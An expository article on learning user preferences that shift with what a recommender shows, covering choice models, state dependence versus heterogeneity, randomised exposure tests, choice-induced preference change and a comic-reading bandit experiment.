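# Learning User Preferences That Change with the Options Shown

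## Why learning tastes is harder when showing options changes them

A recommender is a system that decides which options a person sees, such as the films on a streaming service's home screen or the products at the top of a shop's page. Its designer usually infers people's tastes from their clicks, plays, purchases and ratings rather than asking what they like. This works well enough when tastes are stable. But hearing a song or watching a film can change what a person wants next, or what they believe about the alternatives, so the recommender can change the tastes its designer is trying to measure. Economists call tastes that respond to experience endogenous preferences.

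### The ordinary method

The designer shows a menu, meaning the set of options on offer at one time (some papers call it a slate), records which option the user picks, and repeats. A choice model connects these records to tastes. It is a rule that turns a person's tastes and a menu into a probability for each possible choice, and the usual one is the multinomial logit. Every option *i* has a positive weight *w*, and the chance that a user picks it from menu *S* is its share of the total weight on that menu:

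$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j} = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{u_j}}$$

The second form uses the utility *u*, which is the logarithm of the weight. If a thriller has weight 6, a comedy 3 and a documentary 1, a user who sees all three picks the thriller 60% of the time, the comedy 30% and the documentary 10%. Without the documentary, the figures become 67% and 33%. The user is still twice as likely to pick the thriller as the comedy, and would be on any menu with both. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes this constant ratio, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the key property of the model. It is a strong assumption, but it lets a designer apply what they learn from one menu to another.

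The user is assumed always to take the option with the highest utility, but choices look random because the designer can model only part of that utility and treats the rest as noise. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are given by the logit formula. The economist Daniel McFadden set out the method in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). He recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on earlier work in psychology and had tried the idea on how people in Pittsburgh travelled. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), developers now fit the two-option version to people's comparisons of pairs of chatbot answers, so that a model learns to score answers.

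When the weights are fixed, they can be learned from relatively few choices. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2026) proved that for a catalogue of *n* items and a given accuracy, a number of choices proportional to *n* log *n* is enough to predict behaviour on every possible menu, even if the designer only ever shows two items at once. The weights can also differ between users. In the mixed logit, described in *Logic-Logit* (2026), each person has their own weights, drawn from a distribution across the population. These lasting differences are called heterogeneity. But both versions assume that showing one pair of items doesn't change the weights before the next pair appears.

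### When exposure feeds back

Exposure means seeing, trying or consuming an option. When exposure can change tastes, the designer has to model both a user's preference state, which is their tastes at a given moment, and their preference dynamics, the rule by which exposure changes that state over time. The designer observes neither directly. Users also have beliefs about the options, such as how good an untried genre is or what the system will show next. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, therefore treat preferences and beliefs as separate hidden variables, though each may influence the other.

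*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop with two equations per user. One updates the user's internal state in response to what the system shows, and the other turns that state into measurable behavior, such as a click. In the paper's toy example, a viewer's attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the latest video, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention. If quality stays at *q*, attention settles at 2*q* and watch time at 2*q*². Halving the quality cuts watch time by half at the first step, but eventually reduces it to a quarter of its original level. A designer who fitted a fixed attention span to that first step would greatly underestimate the long-run loss.

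According to Dean and colleagues, standard recommenders do something close to this, since they represent each viewer's preferences as fixed quantities to estimate. The estimates may change a good deal as data comes in, which also creates a feedback loop, but a milder one in which the user's preferences stay the same.

### One log, three explanations

Suppose a music service offers its new users a choice between jazz and folk in two consecutive weeks. In the first week, half choose jazz and half choose folk. In the second week, 80% of each group choose the same genre again. At least three explanations fit these results.

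**(A) Fixed differences.** Half the users choose jazz with probability 0.887 every week, and the other half choose it with probability 0.113. What they hear doesn't change these probabilities. The chance that a user makes the same choice twice is 0.887² + 0.113² ≈ 0.80.

**(B) Changed tastes.** All users start out identical and indifferent between genres. Choosing a genre makes a user like it more, which raises the probability of choosing it again from 0.5 to 0.8.

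**(C) Changed beliefs.** Users have fixed tastes but don't yet know them, so their first choice is a guess. After trying a genre, 80% of users find it good enough to keep, and the other 20% switch.

Economists have a standard name for what happens in B. State dependence is a real effect of a person's past choices on that person's later ones. Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026), in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*, put it in the same equation as heterogeneity. Stripped of prices, the utility of genre *q* to user *i* in week *t* is

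$$U_{qit} = A_{qi} + \gamma_q \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{user } i \text{ chose } q \text{ last week}] + \text{noise}$$

where *A* is the user's permanent taste and *γ* is the bonus for having chosen the genre last time. Explanation A sets the bonus to zero and gives each user a permanent gap of about 2.06 between the two genres, since e^2.06 is 0.887/0.113. Explanation B removes the permanent gap and sets the bonus to 1.39, the logarithm of 0.8/0.2. Explanation C has no term of its own here. Anyone who fitted this equation to users of type C would find a bonus of 1.39 and might well report that listening changes taste.

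The service should act differently in each case. Under A, it should find out who likes jazz and recommend jazz to them. Under C, it should get people to try both genres early, because some of those who settled on jazz might have been happier with folk. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) argues that a recommender slows this kind of discovery when it keeps pushing popular goods. Under B, users have no prior taste to find, and the service's first recommendation partly determines what they will like.

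Mistaking differences between people for effects of their past choices is an old and well-documented error. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) studied employment among married women, who were more likely to work if they had worked before. He found that estimates which handled the differences between women badly "dramatically overstate" the effect of past work on present work. When he handled those differences properly, the effect remained, at least for women past their childbearing years. Both individual differences and past choices probably affect what listeners and film viewers choose too.

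### What a coin flip can settle

This is a problem of identification. In *The Identification Zoo* (2018), the economist Arthur Lewbel asks what could be learned from unlimited data of the type one has. A quantity is identified if, given the model, such data would determine a single value for it. Adding a billion users to the two-week log would produce the same 50% and 80%, and A, B and C would fit as well as before, so telling them apart requires a different type of data.

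Suppose the service randomly assigns each new user to hear only jazz or only folk in the first week, then offers a free choice in the second. Under A, each group is half jazz people and half folk people, so second-week choices are 50/50 in both (0.5 × 0.887 + 0.5 × 0.113 = 0.5). Under B, 80% of users assigned jazz choose jazz in the second week, compared with 20% of those assigned folk. The percentages are the same under C, because users can discover that jazz is good enough whether or not they picked it themselves.

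So the coin flip identifies whether exposure has an effect, which separates A from the other two. This assumes that in B, people's tastes change because they listen to the music. If their tastes change because they choose it, an assigned week of jazz would have no effect, and B would look like A. Psychologists have spent decades studying whether choosing something changes people's preferences.

Separating B from C takes another experiment, such as recruiting users who already know both genres well and assigning them, again by coin flip, one more week of jazz or folk. Under C, they have nothing left to learn, so the two groups still choose alike afterwards. Under B, the extra week shifts their tastes again, towards 80% jazz in one group and 20% in the other. In practice, this test is less reliable than the first. Even a listener of many years may discover something in an unfamiliar jazz record,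 which would make C look like B. B could also look like C if earlier exposure has already shifted users' tastes as far as it can, because another week won't change them.

### Longer logs, and drift from outside

Experiments cost money and irritate users, so designers would rather use the logs they already have. A third week of logs does help show whether tastes are fixed or depend on the latest choice. If tastes are fixed, the order of a person's choices carries no information, so jazz–jazz–folk should be as common as jazz–folk–jazz. If only the latest choice affects the odds of the next one, as in B, users who leave a genre seldom return to it right away.

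| Three weeks of choices | A: fixed differences | B: changed tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Same genre throughout | 70% | 64% |
| One switch, after week one | 10% | 16% |
| One switch, after week two | 10% | 16% |
| Switch and switch back | 10% | 4% |

A large service could tell these columns apart in an afternoon. But ruling out A doesn't establish B, because tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender, such as a local festival, the start of winter or a friend taking up an instrument. Suppose each user always picks their current favourite, and every week 20% of users change favourites regardless of what they have been listening to. This outside drift reproduces the B column exactly, however long the logs are. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) states the general point that when order matters, the finding rejects fixed tastes but does not by itself distinguish state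 dependence from changing types of user or from noise that carries over between periods. The coin flip does separate drift from B, because if favourites change regardless of exposure, the groups assigned jazz and folk each split 50/50 the week after.

Real users presumably mix lasting differences with some state dependence, in which case the log must be even longer. Dano and colleagues need at least three periods after the first recorded choice to estimate the bonus *γ* without assuming anything about how permanent tastes vary between people. They apply their method to households buying soft drinks. The method assumes that the outside influences in the model, such as prices, do not respond to what the household chose earlier. This assumption suits supermarkets better than streaming services, because a recommender's policy, its rule for picking the next menu from the history so far, is meant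 to respond to earlier choices. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which uses data from Netflix, names as its main identification problem that recommendations go to the users who the system predicts would like the title anyway.

Computer scientists distinguish exposure from drift in their work on bandits, which are learning problems where a system repeatedly picks one option and sees only that option's reward. *Online Learning of Rested and Restless Bandits* (2011) calls an option rested if it changes only when the learner picks it, and restless if it changes regardless. A genre that a listener grows bored with is rested, and news that goes stale is restless. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) studies rewards that can only fall. Its algorithm performs close to the best possible in either setting without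 being told which one applies, but the distinction matters when both kinds of decay occur together.

Picture a song that may wear out with playing and a news clip that may soon be out of date, with the song worth a little more today. If the song is going to wear out, the learner should show the clip now and save the song for later. If it isn't, the clip is a waste of a turn. Nobody can know in advance, and Seznec and colleagues proved that any learner can meet a case in which its regret is at least about an eighth of the number of rounds. Regret is the reward a learner loses against a stated benchmark, here a policy that knows all future rewards, on a scale where each round pays at most 1. So the loss per round never shrinks away, however long the learner runs. (A genre that grows on people falls outside these results altogether.)

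If drift is the only problem, periodically discarding past data is a crude but effective remedy. Huleihel, Pal and Shayevitz (2021), in *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments*, took the histories of 247 users of the film site MovieLens, cut each into successive windows, and used the balance of action and romance films in each window as the user's taste. In their simulation, a learner that started afresh every 100 rounds collected about 326 more likes than dislikes per user over 600 rounds, compared with 137 for one that never restarted. Drift may not explain the whole gap, because restarting also helped when tastes stayed constant, provided the learner had begun with only a small sample of each user's ratings.

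The cause of the shifts raises a more difficult problem. MovieLens is itself a recommendation service, so a user's swing from action to romance may be partly due to what the site suggested. The simulation treats every swing as something that would have happened anyway. If exposure caused part of it, restarting would also change tastes, because each fresh start begins with a batch of random recommendations.

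### Four questions to ask of any such system

The first question is whether the user's tastes change, the user's beliefs change, or only the mix of people and outside events behind the data changes. The second is what the designer observes, which might be choices from menus, ratings, or the results of a randomized experiment. The third is what unlimited data of that kind could identify, and which rival explanations it could not rule out.

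The last question is what the designer optimises, and answering the other three does not settle it. If explanation B is true and folk recordings cost the service less in royalties than jazz, the service could play folk to every newcomer for a week, and afterwards 80% of them would choose it themselves. A designer who counts plays and costs would call that a success, but one who wants to serve the tastes people arrived with would have no basis for choosing between folk and jazz, since in B they arrived with no preference between the two.

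## Does a past choice change taste or only reveal it?

People tend to rate a thing more highly after choosing it, and shoppers tend to buy the brand they bought last time. Both habits fit either explanation in the jazz and folk example: that a choice only reveals a taste the person already had (A), or that choosing changes taste (B). Psychologists have tried to tell these explanations apart in the laboratory since the 1950s, and economists have tried using years of grocery purchases.

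### Rate, choose, rate again

The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the standard experiment in 1956. A participant rates a set of items, such as household appliances or art prints. The experimenter picks two that the participant rated about equally, asks which one they would rather have, and later asks them to rate everything again. Usually the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Psychologists add the rise and the fall and call the total the spread.

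The best-known explanation is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. People are uncomfortable thinking about the rejected item's attractions and the chosen item's faults, so they adjust their opinions of both. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people infer their own tastes from what they did, much as they would infer a stranger's. In both theories, the preference changes after the choice.

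For fifty years, psychologists took a positive spread as evidence of such a change. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), showed that a positive spread can also appear when people's tastes stay the same. Suppose a participant's true liking for two prints is 5.5 and 4.5. Ratings are noisy, and both prints happen to get a 5 the first time, so the experimenter pairs them. The participant then picks the print they prefer. The second ratings are also noisy, but on average they match the participant's true liking, so the chosen print gains half a point and the rejected one loses half a point, which gives a spread of 1 with no change in taste.

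The trouble is that the participant's own choice decides which print counts as "chosen", and that choice contains information about their taste that the first ratings missed. The choice doesn't have to be perfect. If the participant picks the better print with probability *p*, the expected spread is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

Someone who picks the better print 80% of the time shows an average spread of 0.6. The artefact disappears only when *p*, the probability of picking the better print, is 0.5, because the choice is then unrelated to taste.

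Chen and Risen found the same mistake in an experiment with no second rating. Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) had four-year-olds choose between two of three stickers they had rated equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third one. The children took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, which the researchers compared with an expected 50%. But suppose a child has slight preferences that rank stickers A, B and C. Once the child has picked A over B, the possible rankings are ABC, ACB and CAB, and C ranks above B in two of them. A child with stable tastes would therefore take B about a third of the time.

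Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the whole procedure with artificial participants who had fixed tastes and noisy ratings. The simulation produced a clear spread after hard choices between similarly rated items and almost none after easy choices. Dissonance researchers had taken this pattern as evidence for their theory, which predicts it because an easy choice causes little discomfort. The artefact also produces this pattern, because an easy choice adds little to what the first ratings already showed.

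When fixed tastes guide noisy ratings and choices, the spread is not always positive, although Chen and Risen offered a theorem that it must be. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), Alós-Ferrer and Shi built a counterexample with a negative spread and showed that the theorem holds when the two first ratings are equal, as with the prints above. They agree that the design is flawed, but because the bias can in principle go either way, they think decades of consistently positive results probably also reflect a real change in taste.

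### Taking the artefact out

Chen and Risen's remedy was to add a control group that makes the same choice after the second rating instead of before it. Choosing cannot have caused any spread in this group, because its members had not yet chosen when they gave their second rating. In the first experiment, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the two they had first placed seventh and ninth. The spread was 2.20 places for students who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 for those who chose after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a conventional analysis, which lacks this comparison, the 2.20 places would have counted as a strong effect of choosing.

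In the second experiment, 100 students made a single choice before the second ranking and knew they would get the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 places for those who had already chosen between the two prints and 0.94 for those who had not (p = 0.06). So about half of the spread was an artefact, and the other half may have been a real effect of choosing.

Other researchers have made the choice uninformative, which sets *p* to 0.5. Izuma and Murayama describe a study by Sharot and colleagues (2010), who told participants they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen actually showed nonsense letter strings. Participants still raised their ratings of the destinations they thought they had picked, but not of those a computer had picked for them.

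Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that corrected for the artefact and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier meta-analysis of 18 conventional studies had found 0.61. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign that unpublished failures explained the result. If the 0.61 and 0.40 estimates are comparable, about a third of the effect psychologists used to report was an artefact and the rest is real.

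The effect of a past choice on taste doesn't seem to extend to every kind of choice. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) tested it with lotteries that paid real money. Participants first chose between a target lottery and one that was plainly worse or plainly better, for instance because the top prize was 20 pence smaller or larger. A random draw decided which kind they saw, and so whether a sensible person would pick the target or reject it. Later they chose between the target and a new lottery that involved a real trade-off. The analysis covered the 586 people who had never picked a plainly worse lottery. Those who had earlier picked the targets later chose them an average of 6.05 times out of 8, compared with 6.02 for those who had earlier rejected them. The planned sample of 650 was large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard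 deviations, so the study could have missed a very small effect.

People have little reason to change their minds about lotteries with stated odds and prizes, though, and rejecting a plainly worse one is easy. Food is closer to what a recommender suggests. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024) found that people's later choices in a long series of snack decisions were best predicted by assuming that each chosen snack gained value and each rejected one lost value.

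Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, suggest how a choice might change a preference. Someone gives a chocolate bar and an orange equally high ratings because both are tasty. Having to choose between them makes the person think about health, and they take the orange. They are still thinking about health when they rate the two again, so the orange now scores higher. Lee and Pezzulo point to an earlier analysis which found that ratings given after a choice contain more information about that choice than ratings given before it. Noise alone would not produce that difference, since it affects both sets of ratings alike.

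If this is right, deliberation is what changes taste, and people deliberate very little when one option is clearly better. A recommender might then affect tastes partly through which items it puts side by side. It is less clear how long any such effect lasts. Sharot and another group of colleagues retested people after three years, but Izuma and Murayama note that Sharot's group reported no significant difference from the control condition at that point. The control condition was also a poor match by then, because its choices were made three years later than the others and may have been more or less noisy.

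### Ratings that follow the number on the screen

Many recommenders also display a prediction, such as "4.5 stars for you", and later ask for the user's own rating. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, tested the effect of the displayed number in three laboratory experiments. In two of them, people saw a system's rating for a television programme, watched it, and immediately rated it. Their ratings moved towards the number they had seen. The effect was linear, so shifting the displayed rating twice as far moved their ratings about twice as far. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they weren't just repeating a number fresh in their minds.

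If viewers' ratings move towards the system's predictions in proportion to the gap between them, a recommender looks more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would give a programme 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but moves 30% of the way towards any prediction shown (an invented figure). The system predicts 4 and the viewer reports 3.3. The designer records an error of 0.7 stars when the real error was 1, and the system uses the inflated rating to make its next prediction. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes this contamination as lowering the quality of later recommendations, and explores an algorithm that adjusts ratings after users submit them.

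To correct a rating, the designer needs to know how strongly the displayed rating pulled it, and ordinary logs don't contain this information. A viewer who reports 3.3 might have rated the programme 3 unprompted and been pulled upwards, or might have ignored the display and rated it 3.3 anyway. Randomising the displayed rating lets the designer estimate the average pull. If one group sees a 2 and reports 2.7 on average, while another sees a 4 and reports 3.3, a 2-point difference in the display moves reports by 0.6. The pull is therefore 0.6/2 = 30%, and only an average unprompted rating of 3 fits both results.

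Even then, the designer wouldn't know whether the number changed how much people enjoyed the programme or only how they filled in the form. According to *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, an abstract for a talk at the Dutch research institute ERIM, displayed recommendations also change how much people are willing to pay, so the effect isn't limited to the rating form. But people may offer more because they take the system's number as evidence of quality, which would change their beliefs (explanation C) but not necessarily their taste.

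### Loyal shoppers and two kinds of urn

Laboratory sessions are short, while records of household purchases can cover years. But nobody assigns the purchases at random, so researchers have to separate state dependence from heterogeneity in some other way. Heckman, whose study of women's employment made the distinction well known, illustrated it with urns. Each person draws a coloured ball, acts according to its colour, and puts it back. With heterogeneity, people's urns hold different mixtures that never change. With state dependence, everyone can start with the same mixture, but drawing a colour adds more balls of that colour.

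The two can be remarkably hard to tell apart. Give every listener an urn with one jazz ball and one folk ball. After each draw, they return the ball and add three more of the same colour. Someone who draws jazz in the first week has four jazz balls out of five in the second, so they choose jazz again with probability 80%. Over three weeks, the urns produce these patterns:

| Three weeks of choices | Calculation | Share of listeners |
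|---|---|---|
| Same genre throughout | 4/5 × 7/8 | 70% |
| One switch, after week one | 1/5 × 4/8 | 10% |
| One switch, after week two | 4/5 × 1/8 | 10% |
| Switch and switch back | 1/5 × 4/8 | 10% |

These are the same percentages as for fixed differences in the jazz and folk example, yet here every listener starts out identical and every choice changes them. A test based on the order of choices would find nothing, because it picks up state dependence only when recent choices count for more than old ones. More weeks of data wouldn't help either. Urns of this type, known as Pólya urns, generate exactly the same sequences as a population whose members each have a fixed probability of choosing jazz, provided those probabilities follow a particular bell- or U-shaped curve called a beta distribution. (For this urn it is U-shaped, so most people lean strongly one way.)

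An outside influence on people's choices, such as a sale, helps answer this question. If a discount leads a household to try a different brand of margarine, and the household is still more likely to buy that brand once the price is back to normal, a permanent liking for the brand can't be the whole explanation.

In *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) used this kind of variation in household purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. They let permanent tastes vary flexibly across households by using a blend of several bell curves instead of the usual single one. Even then, a household's last purchase made it more likely to buy the same product again.

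They also shuffled each household's purchases into a random order and estimated the model again. Shuffling preserves how often a household buys each brand, so if the apparent loyalty came from differences between households that the model had missed, it should have remained, but it disappeared. They then used discounts to test whether households go through temporary phases of liking a brand. A purchase prompted by a low price is weaker evidence of such a phase than one at full price, so it should predict less repeat buying if phases were the cause. The data didn't support that explanation.

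They then asked why past purchases matter. If shoppers repeat themselves to avoid searching the shelves, a prominent display for a rival brand should weaken the habit. If they are still learning which brand they like, the habit should fade as they gain experience. The purchases fitted neither prediction, and the economists concluded that buying a brand creates a form of loyalty to it, which is explanation B. Explanation B may apply less often to a new streaming service than to margarine, because most adults know what margarine tastes like, while a new subscriber has thousands of unfamiliar titles to learn about.

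### Shoppers who moved to another state

Loyalty to last week's brand could wear off quickly. Many brands sell far better in some parts of the United States than in others, so Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) studied Americans who had moved between states to see how slowly brand preferences adjust over a lifetime. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* combines purchase records from about 38,000 households with a survey of where people had lived. For each of 238 types of packaged goods, the economists compared movers' purchases of the two leading brands with those of people who had stayed in the old state or had always lived in the new one.

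When someone moves to another state, about 60% of the gap between the two states in a brand's share of purchases closes right away. The remaining 40% takes more than 20 years to shrink by half and is still detectable after 50 years. Suppose a coffee brand accounts for 70% of purchases of the top two brands in the old state and 40% in the new one. For a typical mover, the brand's share drops from 70% to 52% right away, then takes more than two decades to fall to about 46%.

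Movers face the same shelves, prices and advertising as their new neighbours, so the economists attribute the immediate drop in the gap to those conditions and the remaining difference to what people bought or saw in the past. That difference shrinks slowly, whereas if tastes were fixed for life, someone who moved 30 years ago would differ from the neighbours as much as someone who moved last year. People who moved as children buy much like those born in the state.

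This reading depends mostly on comparing different people who moved at different times. If those who left home decades ago already had different tastes from recent movers, some of the apparent adjustment would reflect that difference instead of a change in taste. The study also can't fully separate liking a familiar brand from believing it is better.

A short experiment that changed what a recommender shows would mainly pick up the equivalent of the 60%, where behaviour changes because the available options have changed. If users' tastes adjusted as slowly as they do for groceries, almost none of the change in taste would appear before the experiment ended. A designer would therefore be wrong to treat the quick response as a change in taste.

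### One curve for every user

*A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works with an ordinary log of repeated choices between two options, such as comedies and romances, and doesn't need discounts or house moves. The method builds on a model of ants, which leave a scent on the path they take and so make later ants more likely to follow it. A user's past choices take the place of the scent.

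The method first computes *R*, the share of a user's past choices that went to comedy. It can give some choices more weight than others, for instance by using star ratings. A user who gave two comedies 5 and 3 stars and a romance 4 stars has an *R* of 8/12, or 0.67. The chance that the next choice is a comedy then depends on that share alone:

$$P(\text{comedy next} \mid R = r) = h(r)$$

Sadhukhan and colleagues call *h* the preference function. It can take any shape as long as it never falls as *r* rises, so a user with more comedy in their past is at least as likely to choose comedy next. The function is the same for every user and at every point in a user's history.

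To estimate it, the method groups all moments when users had the same share and calculates how often the next choice was a comedy. Wherever the curve dips, it merges the neighbouring groups. Suppose 50% of 200 users with a share of 0.4 choose comedy next, but only 44% of 100 users with a share of 0.5 do. The merged group has 144 comedy choices out of 300, so the estimate is 48% at both points. Repeating this until no dips remain gives a staircase, which is the non-decreasing curve that makes the observed choices most likely.

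A curve that can take any shape needs more data to estimate. Sadhukhan and colleagues proved that the error at a given point shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*^(1/3), where *N* is the number of users. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many users, compared with four times for a simple average, whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. The slower rate comes from a trade-off in the width of the steps. A step of width *w* blurs the true slope by an amount proportional to *w*, but it averages over roughly *Nw* users, which leaves noise proportional to 1/√(*Nw*). The total error is smallest when the blur and the noise are about equal, and setting *w* = 1/√(*Nw*) gives *w* = 1/*N*^(1/3).

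Their simulations match this closely. With about 20 randomly weighted choices per user, the average width of a 95% confidence set fell from 0.084 with 300 users to 0.049 with 1,500. That is a factor of 1.71, the cube root of the fivefold increase in users. The theorem doesn't cover the simplest case, where all choices count equally, because it requires shares that can vary continuously. A user with four equally weighted choices can only have a share of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The estimator still did well in simulations of that case.

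For a test on real data, they turned to 20 million ratings from MovieLens and treated each film a user rated as a choice between two genres or groups of genres. The four comparisons covered between 76,094 and 112,340 users each. They fitted the curve to each user's 11th to 15th choices and tested it on the next five. On average, it differed by only 0.019 to 0.033 from a curve fitted directly to the test choices. The predicted probabilities were also close to the observed frequencies, with an average gap of 0.008 to 0.028. Weighting choices by star ratings brought no real improvement. For comedy against romance, with equal weights, the estimates were:

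| Comedy share so far | Estimated chance that the next choice is comedy | Confidence set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.235 | 0.210–0.301 |
| 0.33 | 0.467 | 0.452–0.534 |
| 0.49 | 0.583 | 0.573–0.611 |
| 0.67 | 0.691 | 0.686–0.718 |
| 0.83 | 0.773 | 0.770–0.778 |

The curve can rise even if watching comedies changes nobody's taste, so it does not measure how far watching them makes people want more. Under explanation A, nobody's taste has changed, but lasting differences between listeners are enough to make 80% of each group repeat their first choice. The method would therefore return *h*(1) = 0.8 and *h*(0) = 0.2. It would return the same values under explanation B, where everyone's taste has changed.

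Fixed tastes could produce the general shape of the MovieLens curve as well. Each of the five estimates lies between the user's own share and about 0.7, as we would expect if viewers had fixed tastes that averaged around 70% comedy and their past choices were a noisy sample of those tastes. A user whose record is 83% comedy has probably chosen slightly more comedies than their taste would predict, so the best estimate of the chance that their next film is a comedy is a bit below 83%. The ratings of Chen and Risen's art prints moved apart the second time for the same reason. Reinforcement may also contribute, but the accuracy of the predictions is not evidence for it, because both explanations can predict the next choice equally well.

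The difference matters to a designer who plans to change the system, but not to one who only wants to predict what users will pick next under the current system. A designer who thinks *h* describes how tastes change would expect 80% of newcomers to choose jazz after a randomly assigned week of it. If explanation A is correct, the figure would still be 50%.

Sadhukhan and colleagues suggest adding users' characteristics to the model in future work. That would account for some differences between people, but only those the service has recorded. To go further, the designer would need an equivalent of the margarine discount, such as random changes to the menu. The MovieLens ratings include no equivalent, and they don't record which films the site was recommending at the time. Users can also rate a film years after seeing it, so the order of the ratings may not match the order in which they watched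 the films.

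## A comic-reading experiment and the ways liking can change with exposure

Researchers running an experiment know what each person was shown and when, because they decide it, which isn't the case with the MovieLens ratings. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that checked whether an option's average reward stays the same however often the learner picks it, as classical bandit algorithms assume.

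### Fifty comics in two orders

They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to read 50 comics in under half an hour and rate each from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series on the website GoComics: one about a family, one about an office, one of stand-alone gags, and two of political cartoons, one conservative and one liberal. One group read them in rotation, taking one comic from each series before returning to the first. Another group read them in blocks, finishing all ten from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same 50 comics, so a series' average rating should be the same in both if its appeal doesn't depend on what people have just read.

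Of the 360 people who finished, 316 passed the attention checks, which included questions such as how many characters a comic contained. Of those 316, 40 were in the rotation group and 38 in the block group. The rest chose their own comics or got them from a learning algorithm. The table shows each series' average rating in the rotation group minus its average in the block group. Heavy readers are people who read comics every day.

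| Series | All readers | Light readers | Heavy readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.29 | 0.78 | −0.39 |
| Gags | 0.13 | 0.64 | −0.56 |
| Conservative cartoons | 0.45 | 1.27 | −0.69 |
| Office | 0.05 | 0.55 | −0.65 |
| Liberal cartoons | 0.57 | 1.48 | −0.66 |
| Average of the five | 0.30 | 0.94 | −0.59 |

The researchers reshuffled people between the two groups 10,000 times and checked how often chance alone produced differences this large. They concluded that order affected the ratings of the family series and both political series, and that within the light and heavy groups it affected the ratings of all five series.

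These results are probably less certain than they look. Some people rate everything generously, so ten ratings from one person are weaker evidence than one rating each from ten people. Reshuffling whole participants accounts for this, but the published p-values closely match the study's confidence intervals, which don't account for it because the researchers resampled each comic's ratings separately. A rough calculation from the wide spread in participants' total scores, counting each person once, gives the overall difference of 0.30 a standard error of about 0.23, so it could easily be due to chance. The light readers' difference of 0.94 is still about three standard errors from zero, while the heavy readers' difference of −0.59 is less than two.

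General tiredness can't explain the light readers' result. If comics were less appealing simply because they came later in the session, the series in the last block would be liked less and the one in the first block more, but the average over all 50 comics would be the same in both groups. The order must have mattered, and the most obvious explanation is that ten comics in a row from one series became boring.

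This could mislead an algorithm that assumes fixed rewards. For one group, an algorithm sampled six comics in rotation and then showed only the series with the best ratings. If repetition lowers ratings, those early scores overstate how much the reader will like the next 44. Yet this group had the highest average total, 324 points, compared with 317 for rotation, 302 for blocks and 319 for people who chose for themselves. The gaps are small given how much individuals varied, but there is no sign that wrongly assuming fixed rewards did any harm within half an hour.

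Changes in liking matter for how researchers judge algorithms. The usual definition of regret compares a learner with a policy of always showing the single best option. If people tire of repetition, showing a mix of series could beat showing any one series repeatedly, and a learner with no regret on this measure could still bore its users. Leqi and colleagues therefore recommend comparing learners with a policy that adapts as preferences change.

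Boredom doesn't explain why heavy readers leaned the other way, if they really did. Psychologists have documented several ways in which exposure can change liking, and recommender researchers have turned them into formulas. (Later models also let tastes depend on everything a person has chosen, or let people move towards content they already agree with and away from the rest.)

### Liking what is familiar

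The best-known experiments on familiarity are in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968). Zajonc showed 72 people unfamiliar words up to 25 times each, told them the words were Turkish adjectives, and asked them to guess whether each meant something good or bad. People guessed better meanings for words they had seen more often. This held for all 12 words, and the sound of the words can't explain it, because different people saw different words most often. Zajonc found the same with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect.

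The ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two raised them about as much as going from ten to twenty. A few more exposures to something already familiar should therefore change liking very little. The effect of exposure also depends on initial liking. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, found that repetition made neutral and mildly pleasant smells more pleasant but had no effect on unpleasant or very pleasant ones.

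*Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) describes a meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues of 268 curves of liking against exposure, drawn from 81 articles. Liking typically rose with exposure, peaked and then fell, forming an inverted U. For sounds, the curve bent the other way.

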